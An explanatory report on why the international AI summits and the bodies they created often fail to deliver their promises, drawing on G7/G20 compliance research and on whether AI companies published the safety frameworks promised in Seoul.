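# Why international AI summits and safety bodies often fail to deliver what they promise

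## What the AI summits promised and which bodies were to deliver it

The AI summits are international meetings where governments, AI companies, researchers and civil society groups discuss the risks and uses of artificial intelligence. The United Kingdom held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023. South Korea and the United Kingdom chaired the second in Seoul in May 2024, France held the third in Paris in February 2025, and India held the fourth in New Delhi in February 2026. Switzerland will hold the fifth in Geneva in June 2027, and Swissinfo reported that the United Arab Emirates will follow in 2028.

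Each summit so far has produced a declaration, a political text that governments endorse but that has no legal force. The declarations contain many general statements of principle and some commitments, in which a named party says it will do a particular thing. The summit series has no founding treaty, permanent staff or budget, so the work of carrying out what participants agreed falls to whoever takes it on.

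### The four texts and who endorsed them

The first two summits concerned frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Governments promised a shared scientific account of the risks. They also promised work on risk thresholds, the levels of capability or risk at which a developer or government must act, for example by halting a release. They wanted closer cooperation between AI safety institutes, state-backed bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. Companies promised to publish safety frameworks, their own policies for assessing and limiting severe risks. The Paris and New Delhi summits widened the subject to energy, jobs and access to AI for poorer countries.

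Official lists of the signatories are a better guide than press counts, which vary. The UK government's *Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists 28 countries and the European Union, and New Zealand joined in October 2024. In Seoul, the leaders of ten countries and the EU signed a short declaration, and ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a longer statement the next day, according to *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. China attended the ministers' meeting but did not join the agreements (MLex, 2024). The Paris list on the website of the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) has 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission. Neither the United States nor the United Kingdom signed, according to The Brussels Times in *58 countries, excluding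 the United States, agree on open, ethical AI* (2025).

New Delhi's count of countries and international organisations kept rising after the summit closed. Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026) gave a total of 88, based on IT minister Ashwini Vaishnaw's figures of 86 countries and two international organisations. The Tribune later reported 91, after Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had joined. The numbered list from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has 92 entries: 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency.

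| Summit | Endorsed by | Main promises | Who was to carry them out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 1–2 November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU (New Zealand later) | A scientific report on frontier AI; testing of new models before release | Yoshua Bengio as chair, with a UK secretariat; governments, their institutes and the companies |
| Seoul, 21–22 May 2024 | Leaders: 10 countries and the EU. Ministers: 27 countries and the EU | A network of safety institutes; proposals on risk thresholds before Paris; company safety frameworks | The institutes; no named body for thresholds; each company |
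| Paris, 10–11 February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | A platform for public interest AI; observatories on energy and on jobs; a UN dialogue and scientific panel | The platform's founding members; the International Energy Agency; no named body for jobs; the UN |
| New Delhi, 16–21 February 2026 | 90 countries, the EU and one UN agency | A charter on access to AI; shared tools for trustworthy AI; a network of science institutions | Participating institutions for the science network; no named body for most of the rest |
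| Geneva, 21–22 June 2027 | No text yet | Theme: "Bridging Innovation and Trust" | Fabiola Gianotti, former head of the physics laboratory CERN, leads the preparations |

The signatories change from one summit to the next. Only eighteen countries and the EU appear on all four lists, if the ministers' statement is counted as Seoul's. The United States and the United Kingdom endorsed every text except the one from Paris, and China endorsed every text except Seoul's. So a state that first signed in Paris had never agreed to the work on thresholds, and the observatories announced there have no endorsement from states that didn't sign the Paris text.

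The wording also became looser as the lists of participants grew longer. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) names the ten countries, the EU and the ten companies or laboratories involved in the Bletchley plan for testing models. The companies agreed to support independent testing of the next iteration of their models, so an observer could later ask each one whether it had done so. In New Delhi the 92 endorsers mostly "take note of" initiatives, and "voluntary" occurs ten times in a text of about two pages. Four summits are too few to show that a long list causes vague wording, particularly as the subject also changed.

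### The bodies now at work

Some of the bodies in the table below grew directly out of the summits, but the UN General Assembly created the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue, which the Paris signatories supported, and the Global Partnership on AI predates the summits. Members of the network of institutes dropped "AI Safety" from its name after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025 and made Britain the coordinator, as the UK government announced in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The UK AI Security Institute (2026), itself a renamed safety institute, lists the network's current members.

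| Body | Since | Members | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Partnership on AI | 2020; part of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) since 2024 | OECD members and some other countries | Applied research and policy guidance |
| International AI Safety Report | 2023 | Over 100 experts, with an advisory panel of government and international nominees | Summarise the evidence on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI |
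| UK AI Security Institute | 2023 | A body of the UK government | Test advanced models and study their risks |
| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | 2024 | Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US | Improve and share methods for evaluating AI |
| Public Interest AI Platform and Incubator | 2025 | Its founding members | Support open data, models, computing power and skills |
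| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | 2025 | Independent experts; co-chairs Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa | Give all UN member states a common scientific assessment |
| Global Dialogue on AI Governance | 2025 | UN member states | Discuss how to govern AI |

Outside the series, China has promoted a world AI cooperation organisation with its seat in Shanghai.

### From a signed sentence to a result

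Several things have to happen before a promise in a declaration produces anything, and it can stall at each of them. A specific person or body has to take the job. A phrase like "we resolve to work together" spreads the duty over so many parties that none can be held responsible for delay. Whoever takes the job needs money for staff and a mandate that sets what they may do and where the task ends. There has to be a deadline, so that delay is visible, and someone other than the person doing the work has to compare the result with the original wording. Finally, there has to be some consequence for falling short. This may be a legal penalty or lost funding, but in summit diplomacy it is usually no more than embarrassment in front of other ministers.

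In the Bletchley Declaration of 1 November 2023, the governments wrote that their agenda would include "building a shared scientific and evidence-based understanding of these risks". On its own, that sentence doesn't specify who would do the work, what they would produce or by when, and a workshop would have satisfied it.

The following day the UK government filled in the blanks with *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023). It had commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and winner of the Turing Award, the field's highest prize, to chair a report. The mandate was narrow: the writers would summarise existing research on frontier AI and make no policy recommendations. Representatives of the participating countries would sit on an advisory panel. Britain would set up the secretariat, the permanent staff that organises the work and keeps its records.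 The deadline was the next summit. The UK gave no budget figure, but because the host supplied the staff, the work did not have to wait for contributions from thirty participants. (Mexico appears on this second list and not on the declaration's, hence thirty names instead of 29.)

The later steps were less strict, but they included some checking. The advisory panel agreed the procedures with the chair, and the secretariat organised a review by outside readers. There was no penalty for missing the date, but it fell on a meeting that ministers from the same countries would attend, and they would all have noticed a gap in the agenda.

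An interim report appeared in May 2024, in time for the Seoul summit, where ministers asked for the final version before Paris. The UK government published the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) on 29 January 2025, twelve days before the Paris summit opened. A second edition came out on 3 February 2026, shortly before the New Delhi summit, according to the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). Strictly, the report missed its first deadline, since the UK had promised "the Report" for Seoul and the full text came eight months later. The arrangement also depends heavily on the UK, which agreed to provide the secretariat until the countries settle on a long-term international home for it.

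In the ministers' statement from Seoul, the paragraph directly after the one on the report deals with risk thresholds. The ministers also set a date for this work, the Paris summit, but they appointed no chair or staff. They wrote that they "plan to collaborate", "with the ambition of developing proposals". The UK government's accompanying press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, was firmer and described nations as having "signed up to developing proposals". Anyone checking the promise has to decide which version to hold the ministers to.

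### Output, compliance and effect

Whether a promise succeeded depends on which test is used: output (the promised product exists), compliance (the party did what it said it would do), or effect (the risk or problem changed).

The scientific report passes on output, with two full editions. It also passes on compliance, but less strongly, because the support that countries gave was not demanding. The countries at Bletchley promised to support the report's development, and according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated someone to the advisory panel for the second edition. The report's effect is much harder to establish. In *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), an interview in the online AI publication Transformer, Bengio said that capabilities were still advancing much faster than the ability to manage their risks.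 That counts against any claim that the risks are under control, but it does not show that the report failed, because no one can observe how governments would have acted without it.

The number of company safety frameworks more than doubled in 2025, but their effectiveness in practice remained uncertain, according to *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, which the news agency AAP carried. Counting published frameworks therefore gives too favorable a picture. To assess compliance and effect, a study would have to check whether each company followed its own framework and whether doing so made anyone safer.

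Any summit can pass one of the tests of output, compliance and effect and fail another. Output is the easiest to observe, because anyone can check whether a document was published. Compliance depends on how demanding the wording was, so a high score can come from a weak promise. A government that endorsed the New Delhi text, for example, has "taken note" of a charter and can hardly break its word. Effects take years to appear, and measuring them requires a comparison with what would have happened anyway. They can also occur without compliance, as when a government misses an ambitious target but still reduces the problem more than a modest target would have required.

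### The case for declarations that nobody carries out

Some people close to the summits think it is wrong, or at least too early, to judge them by implementation. Bengio told Transformer before the New Delhi meeting that he did not expect it to produce treaties, but that "international coordination can be informal" and that such summits help. He also expects mounting evidence of risk to bring countries to a formal agreement out of self-interest, because each wants the others to follow rules, and he pointed to the management of nuclear risks as the precedent. On this view, a declaration is useful because it brings a subject to ministers' attention and gives officials wording they can reuse when a law becomes possible.

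According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), several participants suggested that voluntary commitments would need a legal or regulatory footing in due course. Others suggested that governments might presume a model above certain capability thresholds dangerous until its developer had proved it safe. The presumption went no further in Seoul six months later, but 27 countries and the EU signed a statement there that included thresholds, which had been one of eight ideas in the chair's summary.

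The UN bodies are a more doubtful example. In Paris the signatories reaffirmed their commitment to a scientific panel and a global dialogue. The panel released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, days before the dialogue's first scheduled session in Geneva, as Xinhua reported in *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). But the UN General Assembly had already adopted the plan for both in its Global Digital Compact of 2024, which the Paris text referred to, so the summit deserves little of the credit for the report.

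The agenda-setting argument is hard to test because it fits almost any outcome. Its supporters can say that a declaration prepared the way for a later AI law or, if no law has followed, that it is still doing so. The claim becomes testable when a later law or institution adopts a definition, threshold or procedure that can be traced to the summit text. Attention also shifts between summits. The Paris signatories praised Bletchley and Seoul in one paragraph and gave most of the others to development, energy, jobs and cooperation between existing forums.

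### Four suspected causes of failure

If many promises do stall, there are four possible institutional causes. But a change of government has to be considered first, because a new government may not want what the old one signed, even if the institutions have no defects. The UK government's web pages on the Bletchley agreements now carry a notice that they date from the Conservative government of 2022 to 2024, and the United States has signed at some summits but not others. A promise that a state has openly abandoned is weak evidence about the design of the body responsible for it.

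The first possible cause is institutional overlap, in which several bodies hold mandates over the same subject with no ranking among them. Governments may then pass a task from one forum to another until no one is responsible for it. The Seoul leaders listed the UN, the G7, the G20, the OECD, the Council of Europe and the Global Partnership on AI in a single paragraph on cooperation, and a year later the Paris signatories wrote of "avoiding duplication".

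Weak follow-up by ministers is another possible reason summit promises go unmet. Each host picks its own theme, and nothing obliges ministers to report at one summit on what they agreed at the last. If this is the main problem, promises with a scheduled check should be kept more often than similar promises without one.

Promises may instead fail for lack of money. International bodies are funded by assessed contributions, which member states owe under an organisation's rules, and voluntary contributions, which donors choose to give, often for a named purpose. Either can arrive late or not at all. The same could happen to money announced at summits, such as the £80 million for AI projects in Africa that the UK, Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and others announced at Bletchley. Funding for the meetings themselves seems easier to find. The Swiss Federal Council, in *Federal Council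 sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), put the cost of the main event in Geneva at about 6 million Swiss francs.

The last is administrative overhead. Every new network or observatory needs staff, meetings and reports, which leaves officials in a small ministry less time for the work the bodies exist to do. If so, delivery should get worse as the number of bodies rises, even where their mandates do not overlap and their members pay on time.

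## How often G7 and G20 summit promises are kept

The G7 brings together seven rich democracies and the European Union. The G20 adds large economies such as China, India and Brazil and, since 2023, the African Union. Like the AI summits, both have a rotating host and issue non-binding declarations, but outsiders have monitored compliance with G7 and G20 promises for much longer. The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto, directed by John Kirton, has scored members' compliance every year since 1996, and a sister group has covered the G20 since its first leaders' summit in 2008. Their scores give an estimate of how often governments keep promises that are politically but not legally binding.

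The G20's own reporting is a poor guide to how often it keeps its promises. A policy brief for T20 Brasil, the think-tank forum attached to Brazil's G20 presidency, found that the G20 had not made its accountability exercise as open as it promised in the principles it agreed at Los Cabos.

### From a communiqué to a percentage

The scoring scale builds on work by George von Furstenberg and Joseph Daniels, who studied the G7's economic declarations from 1975 to 1989. Ella Kokotsis refined the definition of a commitment in a 1999 book. The current rules are in the Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2026).

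Analysts first pick out the commitments in a summit's documents. A sentence qualifies if it contains a distinct action or goal, is precise enough to measure, binds the members politically, concerns the future, and applies to the members themselves or to bodies they control. Whether a sentence qualifies often depends on its verb. "Pledge", "agree" and "will" count, while "welcome", "urge" and "note" do not. One sentence can contain several commitments. For example, a pledge to reduce dependence on imported energy through conservation and alternative sources counts as two, because each action can be measured separately.

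These rules would exclude most of the New Delhi declaration on AI, in which governments "take note of" initiatives, from scoring. They would probably include the Seoul ministers' "plan to collaborate" on risk thresholds, since the list of G7 commitments in *G7 AI Governance* (Kirton, 2025) has several sentences that begin with "we plan to".

A summit produces too many commitments to score them all, so the researchers score only a sample. They scored 20 of the 148 from the G7's 2025 summit in Kananaskis, Canada, and 13 of the 174 from the G20's 2024 summit in Rio de Janeiro. The sample has to cover the summit's main themes and documents. Analysts may then favour commitments on which members can make progress within a year and for which reliable information exists. As a result, the sample may leave out the promises that take longest to keep or are hardest to check.

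For each commitment in the sample, the analysts write guidelines on what would count as compliance. They look for public evidence of what every member did between that summit and the next. A member scores +1 for full or nearly full compliance, 0 for work in progress or an obstacle outside the executive's control, and −1 for doing nothing or acting against the commitment. A member also scores −1 if the analysts have searched every source and found no evidence.

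At Kananaskis, for example, the leaders promised to sustain investment in programmes that help small and medium-sized firms adopt AI. Canada, France, Germany, Italy, the United Kingdom and the EU each scored +1, and Japan and the United States scored 0. The total is 6 across eight members, an average of +0.75. The researchers convert an average score S into a percentage P with the formula

P = 50 × (S + 1)

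which here gives 50 × 1.75 = 87.5, or 88% after rounding.

An average score of 50% can mean that half the members did everything they promised and half did nothing, or that every member made a start and none finished. *AI for global governance* (Rapson and Kirton, 2024) counted only the commitments that members had fully met, which gave 62% for the G7 and 54% for the G20. The average scores are higher, at 78% and 71%, because partial compliance counts as half. If both sets of figures describe roughly the same promises, about a third of the results were partial, and only about 6% in the G7 and 12% in the G20 were outright failures.

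### The long-run record

G20 compliance has averaged 71% across 447 scored commitments since 2008, according to Kirton (2026) in *G20@20 Review's Recommendations and G20 Compliance*. It averages 81% on macroeconomic policy, 75% on digital policy, and 60% on crime and corruption.

Recent scores are lower than those of a few years ago. The *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026) gave the G7 a score of 80%, compared with 90% to 96% for each of the previous four summits. Four of the 20 commitments scored 100%, including those on biodiversity and border management. A promise to develop a roadmap for a standards-based market in critical minerals scored lowest, at 31%. The *2024 G20 Rio de Janeiro Summit Final Compliance Report* (Wu and Kaur, 2025) gave the G20 an average of 70%, down from 85% for the 2023 New Delhi summit.

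The differences between members are large and fairly stable. Kirton and Rapson, in *Raising compliance with G20 commitments*, found that from 2008 to 2018 the EU and the United Kingdom had the highest compliance, at 85% each, and Saudi Arabia had the lowest, at 56%. Some of this gap may come from differences in how much governments publish. Analysts rely on public sources, so a government that publishes little will tend to score lower than one that did the same things and announced them.

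The United States scored 94% on the New Delhi promises but only 27% on those from Rio. The Biden administration agreed to the Rio declaration in November 2024, but Donald Trump was president for most of the period that the analysts checked. The United States scored 73% on the Kananaskis promises, which Trump had accepted. The Rio and Kananaskis summits covered different subjects, so the comparison is rough, but the scores are consistent with the idea that some promises fail because governments change.

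### The AI promises among them

G7 leaders made 57 commitments on AI between 2018 and 2024, by Kirton's count, and the Toronto group has scored four of them. Two more came from Kananaskis.

| Summit | What the members promised | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Charlevoix, 2018 | Workforce development and reskilling for new jobs | 75% |
| Biarritz, 2019 | Keep exploring ways to share AI research and best practices | 100% |
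| Cornwall, 2021 | Rally partners around a human-centric approach before a meeting of the Global Partnership on AI | 94% |
| Hiroshima, 2023 | Have ministers set up a process for discussing generative AI by the end of the year | 100% |
| Kananaskis, 2025 | Sustain investment in AI adoption by small firms | 88% |
| Kananaskis, 2025 | Adopt AI to help build secure and affordable energy systems | 88% |

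The first four promises average 92%, well above the G7's overall 78%, and Kirton concluded from this that what leaders promise at summits, "their governments then do back home". Four promises are weak support for that conclusion, and these were not demanding. A promise to explore ways of sharing research, for example, is hard to break. The Charlevoix commitment appeared in a statement on AI but concerned retraining and job skills in general. It was the only one the group scored of that summit's 24 AI commitments, 21 of which dealt with risks. The Hiroshima promise had a definite product and a date, and the members delivered. A reporting scheme for AI companies later grew out of that process. None of the six promises obliges a government to limit dangers from advanced models, the main subject at Bletchley and Seoul.

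Digital promises as a whole look more ordinary. An article in the Toronto group's 2026 summit book, *G7 France*, gives an average compliance score of 74% for the 22 scored commitments on digital technology, AI and quantum computing. That average is doubtful, because the lowest yearly score in the article is 72% and several years are above 90%.

There is even less evidence on the G20. Wu and Kaur scored no AI commitments from the Rio summit. The closest commitment they did score, on the transparency of digital platforms, got 79%. Only five of the 195 commitments the G20 made at its 2025 Johannesburg summit were on AI, and Kirton thought most of those five were unambitious.

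The general record is therefore the fairer standard for judging the AI summits. If governments treat their AI promises like other summit promises, they should carry out somewhat more than half in full and start on most of the rest.

### What goes with higher compliance

Kirton and Rapson looked for features that distinguish the promises governments keep. They ran a regression on 5,407 scores for 277 G20 commitments to estimate each feature's association with the outcome while holding the others constant. In 2024 they published a second analysis, using 5,994 scores for the G7 and 7,940 for the G20.

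| Feature | G20, 2008–2018: change in compliance | G7, 1975–2021: effect on meeting the commitment | G20, 2008–2021: effect on meeting the commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministers met | +4.4% (on the same subject) | +30% (before the summit) | +55% (before), +49% (after) |
| Official-level body on the same subject | – | +22% | – |
| Strongly binding wording | +12.3% | – | +37% |
| Specific date | −15.1% | – | −40% |
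| Sum of money | – | – | −55% |
| Member is the host | – | +19% | +46% |

The later figures look far bigger, partly because they use a different unit. They make sense as changes in the odds of compliance, the ratio of successes to failures, which this kind of regression normally estimates. Rapson and Kirton present them as effects on the probability of compliance, but that cannot be right, because their figure of +110% for macroeconomic promises would lift a G20 baseline of 54% above 100%. If the figures are changes in the odds, a ministerial meeting before the summit raises a typical G20 promise's chance of full compliance from 54% to about 65%, and a specific date lowers it to about 41%.

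Ministers' meetings are the factor most consistently associated with higher compliance, in both G20 analyses and the G7 one. Kirton's review of G20 subjects lists them as helpful for climate, environment, infrastructure and employment. Warren's *Improving G7 Performance on Climate Change* recommends holding an environment ministers' meeting before the summit and creating official working bodies to continue the work afterwards. Kirton and Rapson, drawing on work by Marina Larionova and others, suggest that ministers who meet share information and coordinate policy. The association could also arise because hosts are more likely to convene ministers on subjects where governments already want to act. Kirton and Rapson warn against treating their estimates as definitely causal.

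**Having a named body** for a subject also seems to help, though the evidence is thinner. An official-level G7 body is estimated to raise the chance of full compliance from 62% to about 67%. A recent review of the G20 paired some subjects with a lead organisation, such as trade with the World Trade Organization. Compliance on those subjects averages 74%, three points above the overall figure.

The findings conflict most clearly on deadlines. In both G20 regressions, promises with a date have lower compliance, but Kirton's review lists short deadlines among the factors associated with higher compliance on climate, and deadlines among those that help with reform of the international financial institutions. Dated promises may score lower partly because a date makes a promise harder to keep, as Kirton and Rapson point out. A date also makes failure easier to identify, because an analyst can see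 that a government missed it, while a promise to "promote" something has no point at which it has clearly been broken. The lower scores are therefore weak evidence that deadlines cause governments to do less, and Kirton and Rapson accept that leaders may want deadlines anyway.

**The number of commitments** a summit makes is relevant to the suspicion that administrative overhead slows delivery. In the earlier regression, compliance falls as a summit's total rises to 236 commitments, then climbs. But the 5,407 scores come from only 13 summits, and the upward part of the curve depends on the three that produced more than 236 commitments, including Hamburg in 2017 with over 500. Kirton's 2026 review, which compares subjects instead of summits, finds that more commitments go with higher compliance ("the more the merrier"), except on development. Both findings can be true. In the earlier regression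 too, ten extra commitments on the same subject went with 2.6% higher compliance, so a long list on one subject may show that governments care about it, even if a long list across all subjects overloads officials.

Host countries tend to score better on keeping summit promises in both the G7 and the G20. Brazil averaged 69% from 2008 to 2018, then tied for first place with 92% on the promises from the Rio summit, which it hosted. But it had already scored 94% on the New Delhi promises a year earlier, so hosting alone does not explain the rise.

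Together, these features explain only about 7% of the variation in compliance in the earlier study, and 7.3% for the G7 and 8.3% for the G20 in the later one. Kirton and Rapson infer that compliance may depend mostly on things outside the summit's control. A summit designer who followed the whole list could improve the odds, but domestic politics, budgets and events would still determine most outcomes.

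G7 leaders make limited use of ministerial tasks, deadlines and progress reviews. Their summit in Evian, France, in June 2026 produced 172 commitments. Kirton (2026), in *The G7 Evian Summit's Strong Performance*, counts seven that gave ministers a task and eight that had a precise deadline. The leaders promised to review progress themselves on only one.

### Credit for action already planned

A government can score well by promising what it was going to do anyway. The manual excludes most action taken before the summit, but it makes exceptions. If leaders pledge to ratify a treaty, a member that ratified it years ago and remains a party gets +1. A multi-year budget announced shortly before the summit can count if the money will be paid out during the scoring period. Analysts also don't have to show that the summit caused a government's actions, so a government that fulfils a commitment by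 chance can still receive credit.

The researchers reply that a member that stays in a treaty it could have left has made a decision, and that the pledge was presumably meant to bind members that had not yet ratified. They also warn against attributing compliance to a summit without tracing how each government reached its decision. This is a fair defense of the scores' accuracy, but it leaves open how much of the compliance behind an 80% average would have happened without the summit.

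In March 2026, Kirton proposed sorting commitments by their verbs into high ambition, where members promise to do more than before, and low ambition, where they promise to continue, and then halving the score of the low group. This cut the interim score for Kananaskis from 75% to 61%. Before halving, the high-ambition promises scored 78% and the low-ambition ones about 70%. Kirton compared the 78% with the halved score of 35%, so he reported a much larger gap. He was surprised that the ambitious promises had done better, because governments should find them harder to keep.

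Sorting promises by their verbs also has a flaw that matters for AI, because a bolder verb doesn't necessarily demand more work. The sorting classes "promote" as ambitious and "develop a roadmap" as unambitious. Yet a promise to promote investment in quantum technology scored 100%, while members failed to deliver a promised critical minerals roadmap, which was a definite product with minimum criteria and had an interim score of 25%. Without the roadmap, the low-ambition promises would average about 76%, almost the same as the ambitious ones.

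Governments often promise to continue what they are already doing. The G20 Research Group judged that most of the 195 commitments from the Johannesburg summit were weak and largely offered more of the same.

### Action begun, and who decides

The scores measure compliance more than results. In the manual's list of domestic actions, the shallowest is a speech that mentions the commitment, and the deeper ones include new funding, new programmes and changes in the law. The sample guidelines for a 2010 promise on financial regulation give +1 to a country that brings in new policies in an internationally consistent way, whether or not markets become safer.

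The researchers say this is deliberate. They assess governments against their own promises, not against what others think would solve the problem. To estimate impact, the manual suggests multiplying each member's compliance by the size of its economy. This gives large countries more weight, but it still doesn't involve observing the problem itself.

Analysts also have to use judgement, as the manual acknowledges, and its rules sometimes conflict. One rule is to divide a multi-year financial target equally over the years, but elsewhere the manual rejects this method in favour of steady percentage growth. If members promised to double a $1 billion fund in six years, equal steps would require about $1.17 billion after the first year, and steady growth about $1.12 billion. A government that reached $1.14 billion would be on track for steady growth but behind on equal steps.

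The published tables also contain errors. Wu and Kaur's summary of past results lists the United States at −0.38 and 81% for the 2021 Rome summit, although −0.38 converts to 31%. Volunteers do the work without direct funding. Their main safeguard against mistakes is openness. The full Kananaskis report gives 671 pages of evidence, and the group invites corrections and can change a score when new material turns up.

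This matters most when differences between scores are small. In a group of eight, moving one member from "work in progress" to full compliance adds about six percentage points. The G7's AI promise at Cornwall scored 94% and each of its AI promises at Kananaskis scored 88%, a gap that one such decision about one member would produce.

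## The safety promises AI companies made in Seoul

At the Seoul summit on 21 May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen AI developers had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a voluntary text with no legal force. The sixteen included Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Samsung, Mistral AI of France, Zhipu AI of China and G42 of the United Arab Emirates. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit of February 2025. That promise is easier to check than most in the governments' own declarations, because an outsider only has to see whether the company has published a framework.

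AI companies did not have a strong record of keeping safety promises before Seoul. Major developers had agreed at Bletchley to let governments test their models before release, but Politico reported in April 2024 that three out of four had not yet done so, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

### What the companies agreed to

The copy of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, has eight numbered paragraphs. In paragraph II, each company commits to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately reduced, explain how it chose them, and give examples. In paragraph III, each company commits to describe how it will keep risks within those thresholds, for instance by changing a model's behaviour or protecting its weights, the numbers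 that make up a trained model and that a thief could use to run it.

The strictest promise is in paragraph IV, under which a company may develop or deploy a model further only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. In the extreme case, companies "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". In paragraph VII, they also promise to be open about how they carry out these commitments, except where openness would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information.

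OpenAI's framework shows how such a threshold works. A model reaches its "High" level if, for example, it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI then has to put safeguards in place before it releases the model. At the "Critical" level, where a model could help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, safeguards are also required during development, whether or not OpenAI plans a release.

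Under the Seoul text, companies choose their own thresholds, with input from their home governments only "as appropriate". They had no internationally agreed numbers to start from, because ministers did not promise to work on shared thresholds until the following day. The companies' approaches "may evolve", as long as they publish the changes and the reasons for them. The text names nobody to check the results and sets no penalty for breaking the commitments.

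### Who published a framework

01.AI, Magic, Minimax and Nvidia joined after the Seoul summit, bringing the total to twenty companies. The UK government updated its list on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies with a framework in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Six signatories had published nothing by late 2025: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, Zhipu AI and the Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre in Abu Dhabi. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices. METR counts neither as the promised document, so eight of the twenty signatories had not published one.

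Most companies that published a framework did so close to the deadline. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, eight months before Seoul, and METR's first comparison, in August 2024, covered three. METR listed eleven in early 2025, when Nvidia's was still missing, and twelve in March. The count was still twelve in December. The Toronto regressions on G20 promises linked deadlines with lower compliance, but this deadline seems to have helped, at least with companies that were willing to publish at all. The others had little reason to hurry once it had passed.

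Governments did not publish an assessment of the companies' compliance in Paris. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit, graded the original sixteen companies in its Seoul Commitment Tracker. Ten had failed to fulfil some part of the promise, and six of those got an F. The highest grade was Anthropic's B-. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (ITU, 2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, relies on this tracker and lists six firms as fully compliant, four as partly compliant and six as having fallen short.

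Six scores of +1, four of 0 and six of −1 average 0, or 50%, on the scale that the Toronto group uses for governments. That is well below the long-run averages for the G7 and the G20. The comparison is rough because the Midas Project set its own standards, and a promise to publish a new document by a set date is more demanding than many G7 promises.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) has newer evidence, up to 3 June 2026, on nine developers, seven of them Seoul signatories. Five of the seven had a safety framework, but Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) still had none. Z.ai's chief executive had meanwhile signed an open letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. Signing a letter like that is much easier for a company than publishing a framework, which critics can hold it to.

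### What the frameworks commit companies to

Publishing a safety policy fulfils only part of what a company promised in Seoul, and whether it kept the rest depends on what the policy contains. METR compared the twelve published policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine had thresholds based on what a model can do, nine had conditions for halting deployment, and eight had conditions for halting development.

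Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed the frameworks in more detail in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They work or worked at SaferAI, an organisation that rates companies' risk management. They drew 65 criteria from practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored each framework from 0% (no mention) to 100% (the highest possible standard). The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance (who decides and who checks). Two researchers scored the frameworks first, and two others reviewed the scores for consistency.

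| Company | Capability thresholds | Conditions for halting deployment | Conditions for halting development | Score from Stelling and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | 34% |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | 33% |
| G42 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 24% |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | Yes | 20% |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | 18% |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | No | 18% |
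| xAI | Yes | Yes | No | 16% |
| Nvidia | No | No | Yes | 16% |
| Magic | Yes | No | Yes | 11% |
| Naver | No | Yes | No | 10% |
| Cohere | No | No | No | 8% |

Only six of the twenty signatories had a framework with all three elements at the end of 2025. Requiring all three is a strict reading of the Seoul commitments, because companies may define thresholds by means other than capabilities. However, paragraph IV does include halting both development and deployment.

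The median score is 18%. To see how much of the shortfall came from the difficulty of the task, Stelling and colleagues combined the best score that any company had achieved on each criterion. The result was 54%, three times the median. The gap is widest in governance, where the combined best is 75% and the median is 20%. Governance needs no scientific breakthrough, as other industries have had risk officers and auditors for decades. Yet seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic described an executive risk officer in detail.

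Analysing risk is harder, and even the companies' best results combined reach only 39%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many thresholds use words like "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. In Seoul, the companies promised thresholds that make it possible to tell whether a model has breached them, so this vagueness is a weakness by their own standard as well as the aviation industry's.

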